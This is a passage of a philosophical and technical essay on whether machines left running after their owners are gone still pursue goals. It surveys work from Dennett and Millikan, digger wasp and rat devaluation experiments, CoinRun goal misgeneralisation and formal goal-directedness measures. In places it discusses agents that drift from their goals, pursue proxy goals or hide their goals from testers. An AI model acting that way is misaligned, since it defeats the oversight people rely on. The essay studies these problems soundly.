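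If Dennett is right, that counts against the current-want view, on which a derived goal needs somebody who wants the result now. Human goals would be real even though they derive from natural selection, which has never wanted anything. A derived goal could also depart from its source. Dennett notes that people can learn to ignore the interests of their genes, as anyone who uses contraception does.

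### Objections to Dennett

Searle replies that natural selection has no purposes to pass on. In his view, Darwin removed purpose from the origin of species, and people bring their own values to biology when they talk about functions. Because they value survival, they say the heart is for pumping blood. If they thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the noisier heart would be the better heart. Dennett agrees that selection has no foresight, but he thinks it can still favour a feature for one reason rather than another. Hearts spread because they moved blood, not because of their rhythm, and that seems to be true whatever anybody values.

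Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, attacks the comparison between natural selection and a designer. A designer's plan for a corkscrew is enough to explain why that corkscrew is for opening bottles. But natural selection worked on your ancestors' hearts, so to explain what your heart is for, one must first show that it is the same kind of thing as theirs. Nanay considers three ways of doing so:

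- If a heart is whatever has the function of pumping blood, the explanation is circular.
- If hearts have to share a shape, malformed hearts are not hearts.
- If they have to share a line of descent, an eagle's wing is the same kind of thing as an ancient amphibian's foreleg.

He concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a way that human intentionality is not, but adds that this does not show that computers cannot think.

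Nanay's contrast suits a program that somebody wrote line by line, but it suits a language model less well because nobody planned most of what the model does. Training repeatedly adjusts the model in whatever direction improves its score, which is closer to breeding than to designing.

The philosopher Fred Dretske took a position in between, which Dennett reports from their correspondence. Dretske held that no machine could have original intentionality when it was created, but that one that learned from its surroundings might acquire it, as the survival robot probably would in its early days or years. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this view needs a sharp line between a learning period, when an internal state is still acquiring its meaning, and a later period, when the state can be mistaken, and that no such line exists. Dennett added that if trial and error within one lifetime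 can give a state its meaning, so can trial and error over the history of a species.

Both objections are good, but they mainly count against the sharp line and Dretske's refusal to allow innate beliefs. They do not rule out that a machine's own record of success and failure could give it goals that no person assigned. If a machine has such goals, its owner's death need not affect them.

### Why a thing was made and why it is still there

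Some philosophers look for a thing's purpose in its history, so that it does not depend on anyone's present attitude. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits an article of 1973 by Larry Wright with decisively changing the debate. On Wright's definition, as Searle reports it, the function of $X$ is $Z$ if two things are true:

1. $X$ is there because it does $Z$.
2. $Z$ is a consequence of $X$'s being there.

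Hearts, for example, are there because they pump blood, and blood moves because hearts are there.

Ruth Millikan's notion of a "proper function" is stricter, because in the basic case it requires copying. Roughly, a thing has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that did the same job, and exists partly because they did it. A newly invented machine is not a copy of earlier machines, but it can get a function from whatever produced it. If a person's intention has the job of getting water into a cistern, and does it through a robot, then the robot has that job too. Millikan applies the idea to learned behaviour, customs and words as well as to organs and artefacts.

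The water robot exists because the campers wanted water in the cistern. Their departure cannot change that, so the robot keeps this kind of function. This is true of both the robot that runs on a timetable and the one that measures the water. A machine can therefore keep its function forever without ever being goal-directed, and residual programming often has a clear function.

Machines are also the easiest case for the historical view. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* notes that Robert Cummins, a critic of using functions to explain why things exist, made an exception for machines. If somebody put a thing somewhere to perform a function, that function can explain why the thing is there.

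Searle objects that Wright's definition is too broad. Colds are there because they spread cold germs, yet nobody thinks that colds are for spreading germs. Dennett worries instead about relying on the maker's intention, which is a fact about the past and may not help us understand the thing later. Someone may set out to make a pocket watch, for example, and end up with a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. Dennett prefers to work out what a thing is for from what it does well. He compares this with the argument among literary critics that asking the author does not settle what a text means.

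Wright's phrase "is there" covers both why a thing came into existence and why it has lasted, and the two reasons can differ. A watch made to tell the time may remain on a desk because it holds down papers. An abandoned machine may also have been made for one reason and last for another.

### Could staying solvent become an agent's function?

The trading agent lasts because it pays its hosting bill, but that doesn't show that paying is its function. Wright's definition may already count it as one, since the agent is there because it pays and could not pay if it were not there. But that definition is too easily met. It would also count withstanding waves as the function of a hard pebble that is still on the beach because it withstands them, even though that is not what the pebble is for.

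Competition among many agents looks more promising, but it changes only which agents remain, not the agents themselves. Suppose that 1,000 agents have lost their owners, and that 100 of them happen to keep a reserve for the rent. Each year, half of those without a reserve run out of money and stop, while all those with one continue. After five years, only about 28 of the 900 without a reserve remain, so 78 per cent of the surviving agents keep one. Nanay describes the same thing in clay crystals. The fastest-growing crystal may take over a pool, but its structure stays the same, so the competition does not explain why it has that structure.

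Suppose the agents create successors that inherit their instructions and habits with small variations, and that the agents with the soundest finances create the most. Useful variations can then build up. An agent in the tenth generation would keep a reserve because reserves had kept its ancestors running long enough to copy themselves. Because of this history of copying, keeping a reserve would meet Millikan's definition even if no person had ever wanted it.

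Philosophers disagree about whether selection explains what the survivors are like. Elliott Sober, whose argument Nanay sets out, holds that selection only eliminates, and that variation and inheritance explain the survivors' traits. Karen Neander replies that selection helps explain those traits when changes accumulate. She seems to be right, because the survivors of one round are the starting point for the variations in the next. The language-model agents on Spore.fun already create successors, so something like this cumulative selection could happen among them, but there is no good evidence that selection has yet given any of them the function of staying solvent.

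People can do the selecting too, as the Pepsi-Cola franchise holder did. A hosting company keeps an agent's account open because the customer pays. While the investor was alive, he or she also kept the agent for its profits. The investor's death removed that purpose without adding a new one, so the agent is now kept only because it pays for its hosting.

An agent could acquire a function in any of these ways without having it as an aim. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, which removes its rivals for its adoptive parents' attention. Dennett remarks that the chick surely has no inkling of this. An agent might likewise keep a reserve even if nothing in its instructions is about survival.

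### Training, instructions and memory

A language-model agent gets its goals from training, written instructions and the memory it builds up, and its owner's departure affects each of these differently.

A model's developer trains it with a reward that determines which behaviour is strengthened, but *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that the model may not adopt the reward as its goal. For instance, a model rewarded for profitable trades in a simulator might learn to favour large trades because they did well there. On the historical view, the function of that habit would still be to make a profit, even if the habit loses money in a real market. The investor's death would not change the habit or its function.

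The investor wrote the instructions, but their meaning depends mostly on how English speakers use the words, so it outlasts the investor. The philosopher Grindrod has used Millikan's theory to argue that a language model's own words can be about the world in much the same way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that, even if Grindrod is right, this does not show that the model means anything by its words, and so gives no reason to credit it with mental states. That seems correct, and it applies to goals as well, since a model can write "I must grow the balance" in meaningful English whether or not it wants the balance to grow.

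After the death, nobody can explain what the investor meant. If the bank closes the investor's account, the Friday payment will fail. The agent might then hold the money, trade with it or look for a relative to send it to, and the instructions don't specify which. Andrea Tortoreto, in a contribution to the collection *Agentic AI* by Zhang, Pengelly and colleagues, argues that derived goals drift from what people specified in this way, as an agent repeatedly interprets its objectives without understanding what they were for.

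Over time, the owner's absence affects the agent's memory most. While the investor was alive, the agent's records included an occasional correction. Afterwards they contain only prices, trades and the agent's own notes, and the agent draws on them for each new decision. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, tested whether agents managing an investment portfolio kept to the goal in their instructions or took up a competing one. The goals included minimising emissions and maximising profit, and the longest runs came to more than 140,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads. The goals the agents stated at the end generally matched their behaviour, so it may be worth asking an abandoned agent what it is trying to do. But those agents were given a competing goal, whereas the investor's agent would have only its old instructions and the market.

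The agent might also learn of the death from an obituary or a message from the bank. Its response would depend on its training and on whether the investor left instructions for that event.

The table assumes that the agent does not find out and that nobody else knows about the wallet.

| View | The day before the death | The day after |
|---|---|---|
| A derived goal needs a current want | It has the investor's goal of growing the balance | It has no goal, though it trades as before |
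| A derived goal needs only a past want | It has the investor's goal | It has the same goal |
| All goals are derived, including people's | It has whatever goal makes best sense of its behaviour and use | Probably the same, with no further fact about whether it still trades "for" the investor |
| Function depends on why someone made it | Its function is to make money for the investor | Its function is the same |
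| Function depends on why someone keeps it | Its function is to make money for the investor and pay the host | Its function is to pay the host |
| Learning can create original goals | It may have some goals of its own | It has the same ones, if any |

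## Which tests separate goal pursuit from leftover programming?

The trading agent buys and sells on the day after the investor's death just as it did the day before. A log of those trades is not enough to tell whether the agent is pursuing a profit or running a routine that happens to make one, because nothing has happened yet that would make the two behave differently. Likewise, the water robot would make the same trips whether it followed a timetable or measured the water, as long as the track was clear and the cistern was low every morning. Observing more trips under those conditions would not help distinguish the two.

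*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls it goal-environment ambiguity when two goals produce the same behaviour in the conditions a system has met so far but different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose engineers train a system to label computer code, and every label they give it is correct. The system may learn to give the correct label or the label an engineer would give. Both goals score perfectly in training and lead to different labels only on code that would fool an engineer.

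The observer has to change something that would affect a goal-seeker but not a routine. Psychologists have done this with rats since about 1980. Naturalists tried it with wasps a century earlier, and others misinterpreted the results for decades.

### The digger wasp

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in alone, then comes out and pulls it inside. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that when he moved the cricket a few inches while a wasp was below, she dragged it back to the entrance and went in alone again. He did this 40 times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in. The engineer Dean Wooldridge retold the story in a 1963 book, and Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter then made it a standard example of behaviour that looks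 intelligent but is mechanical.

The test was reasonable, but its results were never that clear. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, went back to the original reports and found that Fabre had tried a second colony, where the wasps pulled the cricket straight in after a few attempts. Two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, tested a related wasp on three days. The wasp gave up the extra visit after four moves on the first two days and after seven on the last. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his apparent source, a popular biology book, described it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

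The most thorough study Keijzer found was Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to 15 different places, up to 8 centimetres from the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. A test of a single wasp could therefore have suggested either that wasps keep repeating the visit or that they can stop.

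The repeated visit may also have a purpose that the observer has missed. Prey can get stuck in the burrow if a wasp pulls it in backwards, and Brockmann thought the repositioning was almost certainly an adaptation to this. Walter Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round so that they come out facing the prey, which makes going in again part of getting the prey inside.

A wasp can also be rigid about one step while adjusting other behaviour to the state of its nest. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends and his wife studied a species that repeated the visit up to 20 times in Fabre's test. When they gave these wasps plaster nests and changed the number of caterpillars inside, the wasps adjusted how much food they brought based on what they had found during an earlier inspection. Cosmos' *wasp mums have remarkable memory* reports that digger wasps can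 keep track of up to nine nests and choose the one with their eldest offspring 81 per cent of the time. A verdict of "mere routine" should therefore apply only to the behaviour tested, since it may be wrong about the rest of the animal or machine.

Keijzer suggests that the story lasted because it suited both people who thought insects are nothing like humans and people who thought humans are machines too. People also seem to stop seeing a thing as an agent once they control it. In one experiment, moving shapes that usually look alive no longer did when viewers could start the display themselves. If so, anyone who tests a machine by making it repeat itself on demand will be inclined to see its behavior as a routine.

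### Making the reward worthless

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food looks as if it is pressing in order to get the food. But the sight of the lever might simply trigger the pressing, because pressing has paid off there before. Outcome devaluation separates these explanations by changing what the food is worth to the rat. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did it in three steps:

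1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food. They also received another food that had nothing to do with the lever.
2. The experimenters gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food.
3. Both groups had access to the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing.

The rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than the control group. Feeling ill could not explain the difference, because both groups had learned an aversion, and a later test confirmed they were about equally strong. The rats also could not have discovered during the lever test that pressing now led to food they disliked, because no food arrived. They must have remembered which food the lever produced and combined that with their new dislike of it.

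De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that an animal can pass this test only if it knows what its action brings about and can judge that outcome by its present needs. This definition of goal-directed action is much stricter than the one based on feedback. A thermostat corrects its errors, but it could not pass because it does not know what a boiler does.

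Moderately trained rats pass the test, but extensively trained rats often keep pressing for food they no longer like, which psychologists call a habit. Habits are the closest animal equivalent of leftover programming, because the action continues after it has stopped serving its purpose. Any system might become more habitual the longer it runs, and a simulation fits that idea. In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, artificial agents learned to go to an exit on the left before the experimenters moved the goal to the right. Agents trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps changed course significantly, while those trained for longer were more likely to keep going left.

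Overtraining does not reliably produce habits. Many studies have found no habit even after long training, according to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*. A 2009 study of 31 people did find one. Volunteers learned to press keys for snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those with three days of practice kept pressing for that snack, while those with one day cut back. De Wit and colleagues failed to produce such habits in five experiments. In one, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected one of the two stimulators, which made one pedal useless. Students with 33 practice trials for each signal were no more likely to keep pressing that pedal than those with two.

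A subject that keeps responding may also still want the reward. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, point out that someone who is full may still press for snacks to eat later. They used money instead, and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participants something. Most of the 107 people in the analysis behaved in a goal-directed way. Those who seemed to act out of habit were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about which outcome had lost its value.

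Rats can fail in the same way. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes experiments in which rats worked for sugar solution and then had an injection that made them ill. Only those that tasted the solution again before the test pressed the lever less. In another laboratory, rats pressed less even without the second taste. Balleine and colleagues think that whether rats need it depends on how close the action is to the reward. They trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one illness, the rats did less of the second action but just as much of the first. They cut back on the first only after tasting the sugar again. A tester who recorded only the first action before the second taste would have mistaken it for a habit.

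### Breaking the link between act and outcome

Contingency degradation leaves the reward as attractive as ever and makes the action useless for getting it. The strength of the link is the difference between two probabilities:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{act}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no act})$$

*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a version in which a rat first has a 1-in-20 chance of a food pellet in each second that it presses a lever. During the test, it has the same chance in each second that it does not press. $\Delta P$, the amount by which pressing raises the chance of food, falls from 0.05 to zero, so the rat can do equally well by sitting still. Researchers usually interpret a drop in pressing as a sign of goal-directed action and an unchanged rate as a sign of habit. *Bidirectional coordination of actions and habits by TrkB in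 mice* applies the same interpretation to mice that poke their noses into a hole for food.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, went further and made the action counterproductive. Participants could press a key once a second to win coins. During training, pressing won coins 60 per cent of the time and waiting won nothing, so $\Delta P$ was 0.6. In the test, pressing still won 60 per cent of the time but waiting won 90 per cent, so $\Delta P$ was −0.3.

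In the first experiment, 50 students practised with one symbol on the screen for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for six. During training they pressed in about 90 per cent of the available seconds for both symbols. In the test the rate fell to 38 per cent for the symbol they had practised more and 36 per cent for the other, so four times as much practice made almost no difference. Some students kept pressing often, but they also differed widely in whether they had noticed the change.

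### Testing the water robot

An engineer who finds the water robot working in an empty valley and can't see its code can adapt these experiments. She should first record a week of ordinary trips, then change one thing at a time. Each change needs a control that is just as disruptive but shouldn't matter, like the free food in the rat experiment. For a tree across the track, the control could be a tree beside it. If the robot can learn, the first trip or two after a change matter most, because by later trips it may simply have learned a new routine.

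1. **Block the route.** If the robot pushes against the trunk until its battery is flat, it is following a fixed path. If it goes round, it is trying to get past the tree, but a simple rule for avoiding obstacles would have the same effect, and the detour is no evidence that the robot's goal has anything to do with water.
2. **Move the cistern.** With the cistern 20 metres away, a robot that opens its valve over bare ground is aiming at a place. A robot that finds the cistern and fills it is responding to the cistern itself.
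3. **Fill the cistern.** The engineer does this with a hose, much as an experimenter lets a rat eat its fill. If the robot stays at the spring, the water level controls its trips. If it pours its load over the brim, the level does not. She can then make the gauge read "empty" while the cistern is full, to find out whether the robot depends on the water or only on the reading.
4. **Break the link between delivery and filling.** Say the cistern used to be full by evening on nine days in ten when the robot ran, and never when it did not, which makes $\Delta P$ 0.9. With a drain open at the bottom, the cistern is never full and $\Delta P$ is zero. A robot that learns from its results would stop or try something else.
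5. **Show that nobody needs water.** If the robot accepts radio messages, the engineer can tell it that the camp has closed. If it has a camera, she can let it see the empty tents.

The fourth step is easy to misread. A robot that stayed away from a full cistern in step 3 may keep hauling water to a leaking one forever, because the level is always low and the robot cannot detect that its deliveries are useless. This behavior is better described as pursuing a full cistern with no information about what the deliveries achieve, although it would count as a habit by the standards of rat experiments. The robot corrects an error whenever it can detect one, and it would stop once somebody closed the drain and the cistern filled.

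In the fifth step, the robot has to receive the news. If it has no radio and no way to detect people, it will carry on, and the engineer will learn only that its designers gave it no way to find out. If it stops, it may be obeying the message rather than responding to the lack of drinkers. To check, she can send the message while thirsty hikers are sitting beside the cistern, and on another day let everyone leave without sending one.

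The plankton that follow the light show why this step has to be separate from the others. Okasha reports Wright's point that experiments with artificial light can reveal what the plankton are tracking, because a lamp changes the light without changing whatever normally goes with it. Similarly, a full cistern and people with enough to drink went together while the campers were there, so the engineer has to separate the two.

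| Change | It runs a routine | It pursues a full cistern | It serves the drinkers' need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree across the track | Gets stuck | Finds a way round | Finds a way round |
| Cistern moved | Pours water on the old spot | Finds the cistern | Finds the cistern or the drinkers |
| Cistern already full | Delivers anyway | Stays away | Stays away |
| Drain left open | Delivers anyway | Keeps delivering unless it can learn that this is useless | Takes water straight to the drinkers, if it can |
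| Nobody needs water | Delivers anyway | Delivers whenever the level is low | Stops |

Real machines will give mixed results. A robot might go round the tree and still overfill the cistern, because it can change its route but not its timetable. A routine can also serve people well, as the robot on a timetable did all summer, so the last column is about whether the service depends on people needing it.

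Once the operator has gone, how hard a machine is to stop depends partly on whether it pursues the goal of a full cistern or only follows a timetable. A log across the track is enough to stop a robot that follows a fixed path, but a robot that can find a way around the log is harder to keep out. Even that robot may have no way to detect that its work is pointless.

### CoinRun

Computer scientists first tried the equivalent of moving the cistern on a machine-learning system in 2021. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Only the coin earned points, and it was worth 10. In training, the coin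 was always at the far right, next to a wall.

In the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the hazards competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for.

The agent might have been heading right or heading for the wall. To find out which, researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and continued through it to the right every time. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values when the agent was at the wall. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates alone would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

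A raw score can make leftover programming look like goal pursuit. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of the levels, which sounds like a mediocre attempt to collect coins. But a program that only ran and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava may explain the small difference, and the agent plainly ran past coins it could have taken.

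A little variety in training prevented much of the problem. Langosco and colleagues got far better results when only 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent whose training coins lay anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere. If an unattended machine was trained only with an operator present, its reward would have been the same whether or not its goal depended on the operator, so it may have learned either kind of goal.

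Another of their experiments is closer to the trading agent. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one in training, so every key the agent collected let it earn another reward. In the test, keys outnumbered chests by two to one, and the agent still went out of its way to gather them all before opening the last chest. It had learned to pursue keys, which were only a means of opening chests. A trading agent could learn to pursue money in the same way, and nobody would notice while its owner was alive and wanted the money.

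### Tests on language models

CoinRun agents were small networks that played one game. Recent work applies similar methods to language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent moved around a grid towards a goal. The experimenters changed the layout while keeping the task equally hard, so if the agent did worse, greater difficulty could not be the reason. The experimenters also gave it tasks with more than one goal, and checked whether information about the goal could be read from the model's internal activity before and after it reasoned.

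The closest thing to outcome devaluation is an experiment in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated from Chinese. Each model did every task under two prompts that differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded, such as saving the lives of people of one nationality or another. Judges who had not seen the promised outcomes then compared the two pieces of work to see whether the model had done better for the outcome it valued more.

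The paper reports a gap between what the models prefer and how they perform. Habit could explain the gap, but a model may instead do its best whatever the prompt promises, or give the promise no weight because no lives really depend on an essay. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues identified this last problem with snacks. The gap is still a reason not to use the preferences a model expresses to predict how hard it will work for an outcome.

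An engineer can run the trading agent in a simulated market and, unlike with a rat, restore the same saved copy before every test, so that nothing it learns in one test affects the next. She could close its usual exchange to see whether it finds another. She could fix the prices so that the balance grows by the same amount whether or not it trades, to see whether it stops trading. And she could put the investor's death notice in its inbox to see whether it carries on. If it does all three, it is probably pursuing a larger balance and not the investor's benefit. But it might also carry on to benefit the investor's heirs, so she would need to vary what the notice says about them.

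### Stored responses and missing abilities

A machine could pass any number of tests by looking up the answers. The philosopher Ned Block made this objection famous with an imaginary machine that holds a sensible conversation by finding each reply in an enormous list. The water robot would need a much shorter list. Each of the five changes in the protocol can be present or absent, which makes $2^5 = 32$ combinations, so a robot with a 32-row table of correct responses could pass every test without pursuing any goal.

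The fourth step would be harder to fake because the right response depends on what happened on earlier trips. If any of the 32 combinations can occur on each of ten trips, there are $32^{10}$ possible histories, or about a million billion, which is too many for anyone to write out in a table. A few good rules would cover most of them, though, and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* leaves open how much a collection of such rules can achieve. Its example is a maze-solving program that might search systematically or use a set of handy tricks. One reader replied that the two would behave alike only in the mazes that somebody had tried.

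The objection is correct, but a tester can weaken it considerably by choosing the conditions after the machine is finished, picking them at random from a wide range, and keeping them secret. This is harder with a language model, because its training text may include descriptions of the test she plans to use.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a system has no goal when it only lacks an ability. A robot that pours water on the old spot may have no camera to find the cistern. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows how to check for this in trained agents. When an agent scored badly on the intended goal, the experimenters also scored it on the substitute goal they suspected it of pursuing. It scored well on that goal, so it could still get around the level. The engineer could likewise check whether the robot can drive to the cistern's new position when it has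 another reason to go there, such as a charging point.

A capable system might also hide its goal. A reader of *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* objected that a goal-seeker could behave in any way it liked for a while to deceive an observer. The author replied that it would eventually have to act towards its goal to achieve it. That is true, but a tester who has only a week might not see it happen. The essay accepts that checking for goals probably requires some knowledge of the system's internals, because nobody can try every situation. The engineer could open the water robot's casing and read its program. She could also read a language model's instructions and memory, but the effects of training are spread over billions of numbers, so she would still have to study those effects mostly through experiments.

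## Can goal-directedness be measured?

Each of the engineer's tests gives a yes or a no, but a machine can pass a test most of the time. A water robot that finds a moved cistern on nine trips out of ten is doing more than following a fixed path, and it would help to know how much more. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several formulas that turn such behaviour into a number. Most build on Dennett's intentional stance, the view that a system has a goal to the extent that attributing one helps to predict its behaviour. On this view, one can measure goal-directedness by how much the attribution improves prediction.

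### Scoring a left-or-right choice

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The observer starts with a candidate goal, written as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The observer then works out how something pursuing that goal would behave and checks how well this predicts what the machine does.

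Real machines make mistakes, so the prediction has to allow for them. For each level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as it can be. Entropy is the mathematical measure of that randomness, and maximising it avoids assumptions that have nothing to do with the goal. This gives a family of noisily rational predictors, from one that chooses at random to one that never errs. The score comes from the member of the family that predicts the machine best:

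$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\hat\pi(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

- $\pi$ is the machine's policy, and $U$ is the candidate utility function.
- $\Pi_U$ is the family of predictors for $U$, and $\hat\pi$ is one of them.
- $D$ is a decision the machine makes, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what it observes beforehand, and $|D|$ is the number of options it has.
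- $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the situations the machine meets and the choices it makes in them.

The first logarithm is higher when the predictor gave a higher probability to the option the machine took. The second is the value for a predictor that treats every option as equally likely. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

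Suppose the water robot comes to a fork. The cistern is equally often on the left and on the right, and the robot can see which. The candidate goal is to reach the cistern, so $U$ is 1 if it gets there and 0 if it does not. For a single choice like this, every predictor in the family gives the robot a probability of heading for the cistern of

$$p=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+1}$$

where $\beta$ stands for how rational the predictor assumes the robot to be. At $\beta=0$ the probability is 0.5, at about 2.2 it is 0.9, and it approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows. If the robot reaches the cistern 90 per cent of the time on each side, the best predictor has $p=0.9$, and the score is

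$$0.9\log_2 0.9+0.1\log_2 0.1-\log_2\tfrac12\approx-0.14-0.33+1=0.53\text{ bits}$$

A robot that never misses scores 1 bit, the maximum with two options. MacDermott and colleagues' own example is a mouse that moves towards cheese 80 per cent of the time. Using natural logarithms, they give this mouse a score of 0.19 (0.28 bits) and a perfect mouse 0.69 (1 bit).

A robot that always goes left reaches the cistern half the time by luck. No predictor in the family does better than a coin toss at predicting its moves, so the robot scores 0 bits for "reach the cistern", although it scores 1 bit for "go left".

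| Robot | "Reach the cistern", cistern on either side | "Go left", cistern on either side | Either goal, cistern always on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads for the cistern | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Heads for it 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always heads away from it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the cistern is always on the left, the robot that seeks it and the robot that always goes left make identical choices, and no score can distinguish them. CoinRun had the same problem in training, when the coin was always at the right-hand end. Even if the cistern is on the left only three days in four, the always-left robot would score 0.19 bits for reaching a cistern that has no effect on its choices.

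The fourth row looks wrong because a robot that avoids the cistern gets the maximum score for "reach the cistern". This happens because $\beta$ can be negative, which allows the robot's avoidance to be predicted without error. MacDermott and colleagues defend the result because they are measuring how unlikely a performance is to be an accident, but they also suggest putting a minus sign on any score for doing worse than chance. An engineer would be wise to use the minus sign.

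The full bit for "go left" is weak evidence of goal-directedness, because any machine that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the top score for some goal defined on its own actions. To avoid this, MacDermott and colleagues define goals on things outside the machine, such as the water level. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little.

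### The score after the people have left

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a machine always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. While the campers were in the valley, the robot's trips affected both the water level and whether people had enough to drink. Once the campers have left, the trips cannot make anyone less thirsty, so the robot's score for "people have enough to drink" falls to zero, even if nothing in the robot has changed. Its score for the water level stays the same. Even a robot that was trying to make sure people had enough to drink, and so stayed at the spring once they had gone, would score zero for that goal.

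*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises a similar case, in which the mouse searches a maze that contains no cheese. Every path is then equally good, so the score cannot distinguish a determined search from aimless wandering. The framework in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) may help because it attributes beliefs as well as desires, as Dennett's stance does.

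Another of MacDermott and colleagues' theorems applies when a machine's choices affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one. If nothing else connects the choices with the distant outcome, the machine scores at least as high for some goal about the nearer outcome as for any goal about the distant one. An agent that is goal-directed about next week must therefore also be goal-directed about tomorrow. The robot's trips help the drinkers only through the water in the cistern, so unless the robot can detect something about the drinkers, "people have enough to drink" cannot outscore the best goal about the water alone. The same should hold for the trading agent, whose choices affect the investor only through money, as long as it gets no news of the investor.

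MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a small grid world, where an agent must get past a cliff to reach a goal square while the wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. Scores there add up over many decisions, so they can be well above 1. An agent that always chose the best move scored 37.8 for the intended goal. One that moved at random on 10 per cent of its steps scored only 2.4, and the score fell almost to zero as the share of random steps rose. The drop is probably so steep because the predictors assign a low probability to serious errors, whereas these agents were as likely to step off the cliff as to make any other wrong move.

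In the same experiment, a search for the goal that best fitted the 10 per cent agent's behaviour produced a score of 26.1. A low score for one candidate goal is therefore weak evidence that a machine has no goal. When MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four, the score for the intended goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies succeed at an easy task and success is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing the goal. The search still found goals that scored between 32 and 35, because the agents were heading for the nearest goal squares and a goal limited to those squares was harder to reach by accident.

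An observer cannot calculate any of this from a log alone, and also needs to run other policies in the same environment to see what they would achieve. This is practical for a trading agent in a simulated market but much less so for a satellite.

### Agent or device

MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with pure chance, but the usual rival to a goal is a mechanism. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare those two directly. They call a system a device if the best description of it is a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the best description is a goal that it pursues with occasional errors. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that behaviour $b$ came from an agent:

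$$P(\text{agent}\mid b)=\frac{P(b\mid\text{agent})}{P(b\mid\text{agent})+P(b\mid\text{device})}$$

$P(b\mid\text{agent})$ is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration, and $P(b\mid\text{device})$ is its probability averaged over all the rules. In the ideal version, the weight of a goal or rule halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally short. A program that plays Go well counts as an agent even if it never looks ahead, because the goal "win the game" is far shorter than a list of the program's internal settings.

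Orseau and colleagues tested this with a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The possible rules determined each move from what was in front of the triangle and its last action, which allows about 280 trillion fixed rules.

| Path of the triangle | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent, at about 940 to 1 |
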